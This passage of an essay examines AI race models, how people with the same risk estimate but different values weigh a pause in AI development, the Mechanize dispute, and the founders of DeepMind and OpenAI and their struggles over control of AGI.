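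This model fixes the number of teams, but it can be extended to show why a newcomer might join. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's average payoff, for n teams with enmity e, as the winner's expected safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. In a two-team race with enmity of 0.5 and private information, the risk is 56%, and a third founder with the same enmity who stays out expects a payoff of 0.22. If he joins before knowing how capable his team will be, the risk rises to 62.5%, but his expected payoff rises to 0.25. The two existing teams' payoffs each fall from 0.33 to 0.25, and everyone outside the race bears the added risk without gaining anything.

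These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, let each choose its safety level only once, and assumed that the teams reach an equilibrium. Real companies can change course after an accident or a new law.

### What later models changed

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds. Teams that follow safety procedures give up some of their payoff and advance more slowly, while those that ignore them go faster and, in the basic version, bear the risk themselves. The main results were the same when the harm spread to others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out about a careless team and refuse its products, leaving it with nothing. This matters for someone like Tom because recklessness could hurt him before any catastrophe.

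*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tested such a race with human participants. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The paper concluded that unsafe choices could arise from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only from a taste for risk. A game cannot reproduce the stakes of extinction, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a person with Ida's values would keep acting on them in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry about governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they could not accept lagging behind a rival.

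Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the pull of the prize from the haste that arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. In the paper, three companies divide their computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company usually has more of it when it reaches each new level of capability.

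Gan took the starting numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap between these two risks if Gan removes it first, and 65% on average across removing it first and removing it second. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 44% of the gap on average.

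Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so these figures don't prove that real companies respond to the prize so strongly. The prize in the model is also commercial, and no one in it loves power for its own sake. If Gan is roughly right, replacing Tom with a less ambitious founder would achieve little while the prize remained. Restraint by one company also achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly.

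The prize would disappear if every company published its findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan's companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and openness has its own dangers. *Should AI Be Open?* describes a hypothetical world that tries to stop any country from monopolising nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for building one. That world destroys itself within a week.

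Later work has also complicated the result on information. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A firm that wants to hold back probably needs some assurance that its rival is doing the same. Not knowing a rival's capabilities may therefore reduce the danger when teams cannot make a deal but increase it when they are trying to keep one.

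### Why a warning also advertises the prize

Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software sees neither great danger nor great power in it. To understand how AI could end humanity, he has to accept that a machine could outwit governments and armies. He will then also see how valuable controlling such a machine might be.

Suppose Tom attends a lecture on AI risk. Beforehand, he thinks that starting an AI company adds nothing to the risk and that success would bring him a fortune worth 1% of V. With q at 25%, starting one is worth 0.25% of V to him. The lecturer persuades him that it would add two percentage points of risk, but also that whoever controls AGI could run the world, which Tom values at 20% of V. Starting a company is now worth 3% of V to him, twelve times as much as before. Ida hears the same lecture and believes all of it, but she puts no value on control. Starting a company was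 worth nothing to her before the lecture and is now worth −2% of V.

In an online discussion of AI, Tamsin Leake said that warnings probably do more harm by inspiring people to build powerful AI than good by frightening others, though she wasn't sure. One sufficiently capable builder could kill everyone, and the people who were frightened would struggle to stop every builder. If a lecturer persuades 100 people and one of them becomes Tom, the other 99 must together reduce the risk by two percentage points to make up for him. Each would have to reduce it by about 0.02 points, which is equivalent to preventing 1.6 million expected deaths among people alive today.

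*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* makes the related complaint that donors gave money to people they trusted to reduce the danger from AI, and that the money made the problem worse through OpenAI. Its author expected that further information might change this opinion a good deal.

The lecturer is to blame under Leake's arithmetic only if Tom would not have heard about AGI from someone else. By September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies had signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan discusses, so ambitious people would by then have learned of AI's power even if lecturers kept quiet about it. Leake's argument applies more to the years when few people took AGI seriously.

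Recruiters can still choose what to emphasise. Nanda's pitch encourages newcomers to be ambitious and to look for technologies with enormous effects, which Tom could hear as an invitation to seek power. A recruiter who stresses how hard it would be for anyone to control AGI lowers Tom's estimate of q. With d at two points and control worth 20% of V, joining is no longer worthwhile for him once q falls below 10%. This may not work on someone who is sure he would be the exception. Warnings about engineered pandemics are less likely to tempt someone who wants power, because a pathogen that kills everyone would leave its maker with nobody to rule.

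## Do people with the same risk estimate but different values choose differently?

Allies can disagree about AI even when none of them wants to control it. One example comes from a later comment under Nanda's post, apparently by Matthew Barnett, who had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies and forecasts AI progress. Barnett thought Nanda had perhaps been right in 2022 that believing in a small risk was enough to decide what to do. But some effective altruists had since begun to call for a pause in AI development, and Barnett argued that someone who accepts the risk can still reasonably oppose a pause if they care mainly about people alive today.

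### What a ten-year pause would cost

Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a ten-year pause would halve it, which Barnett considered optimistic. About 63 million people die each year, and he took 68 million as a likely average for the period. If AI-assisted medicine would have saved them all, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, equal to 8.3% of everyone alive. It would also lower each living person's chance of dying because of AI by one percentage point, saving about 82 million lives in expectation. The pause would therefore lose about eight times as many lives as it saves. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would lose 136 million lives to save 82 million.

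The total view reverses the answer. Suppose humanity could last another billion years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years. That makes 100 million new lives a year, or a hundred million billion in all. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds a million billion expected lives, over a million times the 680 million lost to the pause. The pause also delays the good future by ten years, but that is only a hundred-millionth of the billion years. On these invented numbers, it would be worth waiting about ten million years to gain the one point. Bostrom showed in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile on such a view if they lower existential risk, as he recalls in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

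Two people who agree on every number in Barnett's example can disagree about the pause by a factor of millions, and neither has to be selfish or ambitious. But the numbers matter too. For someone who counts only the living, a ten-year pause breaks even if it cuts the risk by 8.3 points. So halving a 20% risk, the top of Nanda's range, would justify the pause, while halving a 10% risk, the bottom of it, would not. The answer also depends on how much AI would improve medicine. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the pause in Barnett's example would lead to 68 million deaths, slightly fewer than it would be expected to prevent.

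Age also matters. According to Bostrom, healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05–0.08% chance of dying in any year, which adds up to less than 1% over a ten-year pause. A purely self-interested student could therefore favour the pause while her equally self-interested grandmother opposed it. Barnett acknowledged that deaths from ageing fall mostly on the old, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people of any age.

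Nanda agreed that long pauses look much worse to people who are not longtermists. He doubted, without much confidence, that many people hold a strict person-affecting view. He thought plenty of people care about their grandchildren, their legacy and the survival of humanity without being total utilitarians, and that many see death from old age as natural and acceptable. Barnett answered that people's opinions depend heavily on how the question is framed. He thought people would be much more willing to press ahead with AI if they heard that it would probably save their own relatives and that the risk of extinction was only 1–2%.

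Nanda's other reply was that most safety work involves no such trade. He works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which doesn't delay new medicines. Much the same is true of testing models for dangerous abilities or talking to China about AI. He didn't expect the world to pause AI development without much stronger evidence of danger, and even then probably for no more than 6 to 24 months. That evidence would also raise his estimate of the risk, making a pause easier to justify. This limits the disagreement to a few decisions, but they include some of the biggest that people in the field could hope to influence.

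### How much risk is worth taking

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked what chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes people richer by g = 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. He measures v, the value of a year of life, in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. Another year of AI costs δv and gains g, so society should carry on as long as

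δv < g.

If δ is 1%, society should keep using the AI until v, the value of life, reaches 10. That value rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and less use for another purchase. How fast it rises depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, during which the total chance of extinction is 33%. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 after only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, however, society should not use the AI at all, because the first year would bring a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%.

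Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. He calculated how the largest extinction risk worth accepting depends on γ and on what AI would bring if people survived. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
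|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth adds little, because the wellbeing it can bring has a ceiling. Longer life has no such ceiling, and both it and the danger can be measured in years of life. A person who would otherwise die of cancer has some reason to accept a chance of dying from AI instead.

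These differences in γ don't fit neatly into a recruiter's questions about facts and morals. Someone with a low γ may care about strangers as much as anyone, but thinks that great wealth would do them a lot of good. Jones (2025) wondered in slides from November whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If they are, a founder could share Ida's estimate of the danger and her concern for others, and still accept seven times the risk she would for the sake of growth.

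Longtermism doesn't always lead to caution in Jones's model either. Giving the future more weight lowered the acceptable risk for γ = 2 and unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But when AI also halved the death rate, giving the future more weight raised the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones gives a simpler example in which doubling everyone's lifespan also doubles the number of people alive at any time. A utilitarian who gives future people full weight would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that.

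That result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, and a longtermist who could have the same long lives more safely a century later should certainly wait. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. He found an error in his code in August 2025, and in the corrected version some pause was best in certain cases.

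Bostrom's 2026 paper takes up the question of timing for people now alive. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

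(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit is about 33%.

Bostrom says this first model doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he adds several complications. In one version, safety research lowers the risk over time, so the choice is about when to launch. Waiting is then usually worthwhile for a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after the first full AGI exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly, then wait some months or a few years before deploying the system widely. People who are old, ill or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch.

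The same philosopher has argued for very long delays on one moral view and for short ones on another. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he has left out other important factors, including the view that lowering existential risk comes first. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström nevertheless took him to be arguing for acceleration, which Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Despite their different values, longtermists and people who count only the living could support the same short pause just before deployment. They would disagree about whether to extend it if, after those few months, the remaining risk was, say, 5%.

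They may also agree that the risk justifies large spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that Americans implicitly put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. In most of the cases he considered, this justified spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations were given no weight. This supports Nanda's view that people can back a great deal of safety work without agreeing about the distant future.

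Selfishness makes it harder for people to agree on how much risk to accept. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. The paper raises the concern that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, because it may lower the danger just enough for a selfish developer to accept it.

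### Survival, a better future and recovery

People who want humanity to survive can also disagree about whether survival is the main thing to work on. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2025) compares surviving with flourishing, meaning how good the future is if humanity survives. He supposes an 80% chance of surviving this century, followed by a future only 10% as good as the best one people could feasibly reach. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk alone, would raise its worth from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where people survive, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much.

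The 10% is partly a moral judgement. MacAskill thinks that a world like today's without its worst faults, and with plenty of what people now want, might still fall far short of the best. Someone else might consider that world 90% as good as any future could be. If she also expects it to come about if humanity survives, then at the same 20% risk, ending the danger is worth 18% of the best possible future to her, and perfecting the future only 8%. Even if she and MacAskill agreed on every fact about AI, she would work on preventing extinction while he studied who will own resources in space or whether AI systems should have rights.

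MacAskill claims only that work on survival and work on improving the far future are of broadly similar priority, not that people should abandon the first. He limits his claim because he thinks it is less clear that anyone can do much to improve the far future, which he calls the strongest argument against his view. The 36-fold gap measures how much there is to gain, and a recruit also has to ask how much of that gain a year's work would achieve.

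People who agree on the risk of a pandemic can similarly differ over whether to fund prevention or recovery. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 99% of people, after which the survivors have an even chance of rebuilding civilisation. One project lowers the chance of the pandemic to 0.9%. Another leaves that chance unchanged but stores food, tools and manuals that raise the survivors' chance of rebuilding to 90%. The first project saves about eight million people alive today, on average, while the second helps fewer than one million. But the second raises the chance that civilisation lasts by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the first. A donor who counts only people alive today should therefore choose prevention, while a longtermist should choose the stores.

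Nanda wasn't very worried about this kind of split. He guessed that work to prevent lesser disasters reduces existential risk perhaps 3 to 30 times less efficiently than work aimed at it directly. Mau replied that this was a good reason to teach longtermism, because a week of reading that made someone ten times more effective would be well worth including.

Surveys show only roughly how many people in the field would divide this way. Effective altruists' lukewarm support for longtermist priorities suggests that many people who work alongside longtermists don't give the far future overriding weight. But a person may prefer malaria drugs to AI safety because she doubts that safety research works, and a survey that ranks causes can't separate that belief from a moral view.

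### The Mechanize dispute

A split of this kind became public in April 2025, when Barnett and two colleagues from Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a company that would help automate all ordinary work. It would build simulated workplaces where AI systems could practise whole jobs, and tests to measure their performance. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted "vast abundance" and much higher living standards, and said they wanted to bring these about as soon as possible. They also called the market "absurdly large", since workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year.

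Many people in AI safety had regarded Epoch as an ally. It had received money from Open Philanthropy ($9 million, according to one commenter) and had advertised for staff and donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the campaigner for a pause, told Besiroglu he was a traitor and that the company was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI".

Chris Leong made the charge more carefully, arguing that forecasting groups need staff with varied opinions and need other people to be able to share information with them freely. He argued that both become harder if employees may use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom". He thought the departures would damage trust and make it harder for Epoch to raise money. He concluded that employers should ask whether they want to empower a candidate, because a job gives people skills and standing that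 they keep when they leave. He might still want to empower people who disagreed with him about nearly everything if they were honest, wise and responsible.

Barnett denied betraying anyone. He said he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. He also said Mechanize was a separate company with its own investors and did not plan to make meaningful use of data or tools from his earlier jobs. Leong thought the word "meaningful" still allowed some use. Barnett rejected the idea that a researcher must follow the wishes of a former employer's donors forever. Other commenters pointed out that he had argued in public against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so nobody who read him could have been misled about his views. One suggested that people who accept substantial support from one side might owe it a period of not working for the other, but doubted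 that Barnett had broken such a rule.

Barnett still considered himself an effective altruist. He said he continued to support using evidence to improve the world, prioritizing larger problems, and not discriminating against foreigners or other species. Nanda guessed that Mechanize would do more harm than good, but did not object to Barnett calling himself an effective altruist, as long as Barnett was sincere about his reasons. A critic suggested that money can distort people's judgement without their noticing, but said there was no way to know whether that had happened here. Barnett held his opinions before the company existed, though it gave him a financial interest in keeping them.

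Some of the disagreement was clearly empirical. Barnett thought a software singularity was unlikely, meaning he doubted that AI systems would improve their own software at a runaway pace. One commenter said that a co-founder of Mechanize expected AGI to be 30 to 40 years away. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, thought the quarrel seemed to be more about facts than fundamental values.

But when Leong complained that the company was targeting software engineering directly, Barnett replied that he would favour such work even if he expected a software singularity. His main reason was that faster progress would soon bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably doing enough long-term harm to outweigh them. Like his calculation about the pause, this gives weight to people alive today. It also rests on a factual claim about long-term harm, and a longtermist who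 believed that claim might support Mechanize too.

The clearest sign of a difference in values came from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, who stayed behind. He wrote that he supported faster AI development, partly because he had become more sceptical about the danger of AI as he learned more. But he also considered a hypothetical choice with the facts held fixed. He would refuse to wait 100 years to lower the chance that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold, though he didn't think the world was likely to face such a choice.

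Sevilla said he "selfishly" wanted himself, his friends and his family to benefit from AI, and some readers took this as an admission that he put them before everyone else. He replied that he also cared about the wider world, and that he had turned down opportunities at leading AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. His refusal of the offer doesn't require favouritism. If "bad for the world" means that everyone dies, a century's delay would save about 1.1 billion of the people now alive, on average, but nearly all eight billion would die of other causes before it ended. Anyone who counted only people now alive, and expected AI to lengthen their lives greatly, would also refuse. On the total view, which counts future people too, a 14-point increase in the chance of survival would easily justify the delay.

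## Did the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI accept the risk and seek control anyway?

Barnett and Sevilla both thought the danger from AI was small enough to press ahead, but several founders of DeepMind and OpenAI thought it was large and said so before they had a company to promote. These founders are therefore the main historical test of the claim that people can believe in the danger and still accept more of it in return for power.

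Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of its founders, brought against it in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through the case and OpenAI's own posts. The founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence than later statements. But both sides chose extracts that helped their case, and the founders were also trying to persuade each other when they wrote.

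### DeepMind

Shane Legg ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He hoped that careful preparation could avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later, the blogger Alexander Kruel asked him how likely AI was to wipe people out. Legg said that the chance of this happening within a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of engineered pathogens.

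DeepMind also found early backers among people who shared this worry. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's research institute, and got to know Peter Thiel there. Thiel helped to fund the institute, and his venture fund invested in DeepMind. Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a donor to work on existential risk. Both have said they invested partly to keep an eye on the technology.

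Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders asked for two conditions, a board to oversee ethics and safety and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never announced who sat on the board. In 2019 *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* described a further agreement that would give an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for more independence, on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team and put Hassabis in charge of both. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a promise not to use AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

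Legg's belief in the risk is well documented. DeepMind's founders wanted money, computing power and some say over what Google did with the results. People seeking sole control of AGI would be unlikely to sell their company, so the founders seem more likely to have needed capital and believed that careful people should build it first. Self-interest is still possible, because the sale made them rich and an independent DeepMind would have left them with more power than they had inside Google. Far fewer of their private messages are public than those of OpenAI's founders, so any judgement of their motives is less certain.

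Musk wrote in a February 2016 email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes another email, in which two of his co-founders recalled his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" and said they shared it. In these emails, neither Musk nor his co-founders cited anything Hassabis had said or done to suggest that he wanted a dictatorship.

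### Someone other than Google

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wanted governments to regulate it. On 25 May he told Musk by email that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up.

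Altman's argument starts from the claim that nobody can stop AI. If that is true, a new laboratory adds little danger and mainly affects who wins. He gave no reason for being nearly certain that AI couldn't be stopped, and he didn't compare the project with spending the same effort on regulation. A month later he suggested waiting until the project was under way before releasing a letter that called for regulation.

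On 24 June Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also wanted to pay researchers partly in shares of other YC companies, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

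Altman was trying to limit conflicts of interest, and five people are a better check than one. Still, a project meant to spread power would have started by giving five wealthy Americans the final say over how to use AGI. Neither man raised that as a problem in the emails.

Musk had warned publicly about AI since 2014, when he said it might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He said in April 2016 that the founders created OpenAI to make sure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Fortune (2025) also describes fear of DeepMind as a big motivation at the time. The emails from 2015 are equally consistent with a sincere belief that joining the race would improve the outcome and with an ambition like Tom's.

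### Hiring for talent

On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that their "most important consideration is recruitment of the best people". In their emails about hiring, the founders discussed skill, salaries and rival offers, but did not discuss asking candidates whether they thought AI was dangerous. Greg Brockman, who led the hiring, wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. In his draft of the announcement's opening, Altman promised to benefit humanity and did not mention extinction.

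OpenAI competed with DeepMind for researchers from the start. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers", so the day after the launch OpenAI raised its founding researchers' pay from $175,000 to $275,000. It also asked them to promise to ignore other offers. When Brockman asked in February 2016 how much to offer later hires, Musk told him to go higher, saying they would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind".

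The founders also used openness to recruit. In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails sent Musk the essay *Should AI Be Open?* and warned him that publishing research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, accepted part of the argument. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for now, at least for recruitment.

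This traded a little safety for talent, though AI was so weak in 2016 that the added danger was probably tiny. The founders also didn't hide their plans entirely. Two months later, Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that giving research away might not always be best.

A company that hires this way will employ many people who don't share its founders' fears. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that Altman had written to staff in 2019 about competing "tribes" within OpenAI, only one of them focused on safety. That group did have a voice in January 2018, when the founders were considering selling a digital currency to raise money. Altman told Musk that the safety team had "a lot of concerns" and that he wanted its agreement. Musk rejected the sale ten days later because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, so it's unclear how much the safety team's concerns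 mattered.

### The fight over control in 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would not be enough. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 AI training chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost about $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run them. He thought AGI might eventually need nearly $10 billion of hardware. The researcher Andrej Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at about $250 million, not counting computing. OpenAI said that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others (Fortune, 2024). In 2015 Musk had offered to announce a $1 billion commitment and cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

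The shortage of money was therefore real, and it explains why OpenAI changed its structure, but not why it was racing. The shortage mattered only because the founders meant to stay at the forefront of AI. Sutskever's list of what it took to build safe AGI began with having the best AI results each year. A laboratory that studied safety without joining the race would have needed far less money.

OpenAI (2024) says in a company post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, that everyone, including Musk, had agreed by the summer of 2017 to create a for-profit company. They then fell out over who would run it.

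| Founder | What he wanted in 2017 | What he wrote or said about control |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 50–60% of the shares, the post of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors | He would "unequivocally have initial control", but "this will change quickly" |
| Altman | The post of chief executive, according to Brockman and Sutskever | In 2015, that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" |
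| Brockman | At first, an equal split of the shares | With Sutskever, that OpenAI had to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" |
| Sutskever | A new company bound to a mission of reducing existential risk by building friendly AGI | With Brockman, that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" |

Musk's letter of 13 September does describe a way for his control to shrink. He would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold one seat each, giving him four of seven votes. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16, and at 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. Two of the other founders could also have blocked a new director, but they had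 no majority to protect.

Musk thought the rule hardly mattered because, in his experience, boards of sensible people rarely split over a vote. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he also gave other reasons in conversation. He reportedly said that he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. When they discussed who would succeed him, he reportedly talked about his children controlling AGI. Musk was suing OpenAI when it published this account, three months before the trial.

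Musk wrote that no one person should control AI, and less than a year and a half later he was asking for initial control of a company that meant to build AGI. He may have seen no contradiction. If he thought Hassabis would abuse AGI and he himself would not, he could see his own control as a way to prevent a dictatorship. Confidence in his own good intentions fits the documents at least as well as self-interest does. That confidence concerns who may hold power, not whether extinction is bad.

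Sutskever and Brockman raised this on 20 September, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that he had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown them during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also credited him with holding firm on the issue of long-term control of AGI, which they had been ready to ignore.

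Their account of their own motives comes closest to admitting the trade. They wrote that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pressed the question of control because "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" Weeks earlier they had told Musk's associate Shivon Zilis that they would never let one person have absolute control of AGI. But she judged that they might accept his having nearly full control for a time if he gave the company 5–10 hours a week. So two people who believed in the danger and said they wanted to avoid a dictatorship almost agreed to a structure that they thought could produce one. They realized this before agreeing, told the others, and lost Musk's money as a result.

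Musk replied within ten minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to Zilis, Altman also said privately that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

### Brockman's notes

Brockman's private notes became the most quoted evidence in the lawsuit. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", as Fortune (2026) reports from a court order. The notes show that he was thinking about both money and control, but not which mattered more to him.

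On 6 November Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a profit-making company with a public purpose. He added that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers quoted this as evidence that the others deceived him. OpenAI published longer extracts and argued that Brockman was explaining why he should not accept Musk's terms, and that he never accepted them. In the same notes, Brockman called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him, and wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

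In these notes, Brockman seems to have wanted to be rich and to be rid of a domineering partner, and to have worried about being honest. He would have passed most tests a recruiter might set for belief in the risk, and several for values.

By January 2018 he was telling Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and not destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", which seems odd if it was a conviction, but he may have meant only that it helped them hire. He also believed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. If he had been right, joining the race would have been an excellent way to lower the risk. But in July 2023 OpenAI set up a new team to solve the central problems of controlling superintelligence within four years.

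Musk now said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" against Google and that only Tesla, his car company, could pay for a serious rival. The others refused to merge with Tesla, and he resigned in February. The public reason was a conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI. OpenAI says he told staff as he left that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

### Profit, dismissal and departures

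Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Someone who joins a race only to lower the risk should be glad to make that promise. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never publicly invoked the promise.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. OpenAI says it "saw no alternative", given the capital it needed. Musk asked it to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new arm, and OpenAI says he turned down shares several times. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares either. This counts against the simplest charge of self-interest, that the motive was money,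 although running such a company brings influence even without shares.

The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

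Helen Toner, one of those three, later alleged that Altman had kept information from the board for years, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. A law firm that investigated for the new board found that trust had broken down, that concern about the safety of OpenAI's products had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he should have handled his disagreement with one director with more grace. At the 2026 trial he faced testimony from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that he said he had not seen her testimony and believed himself to be honest.

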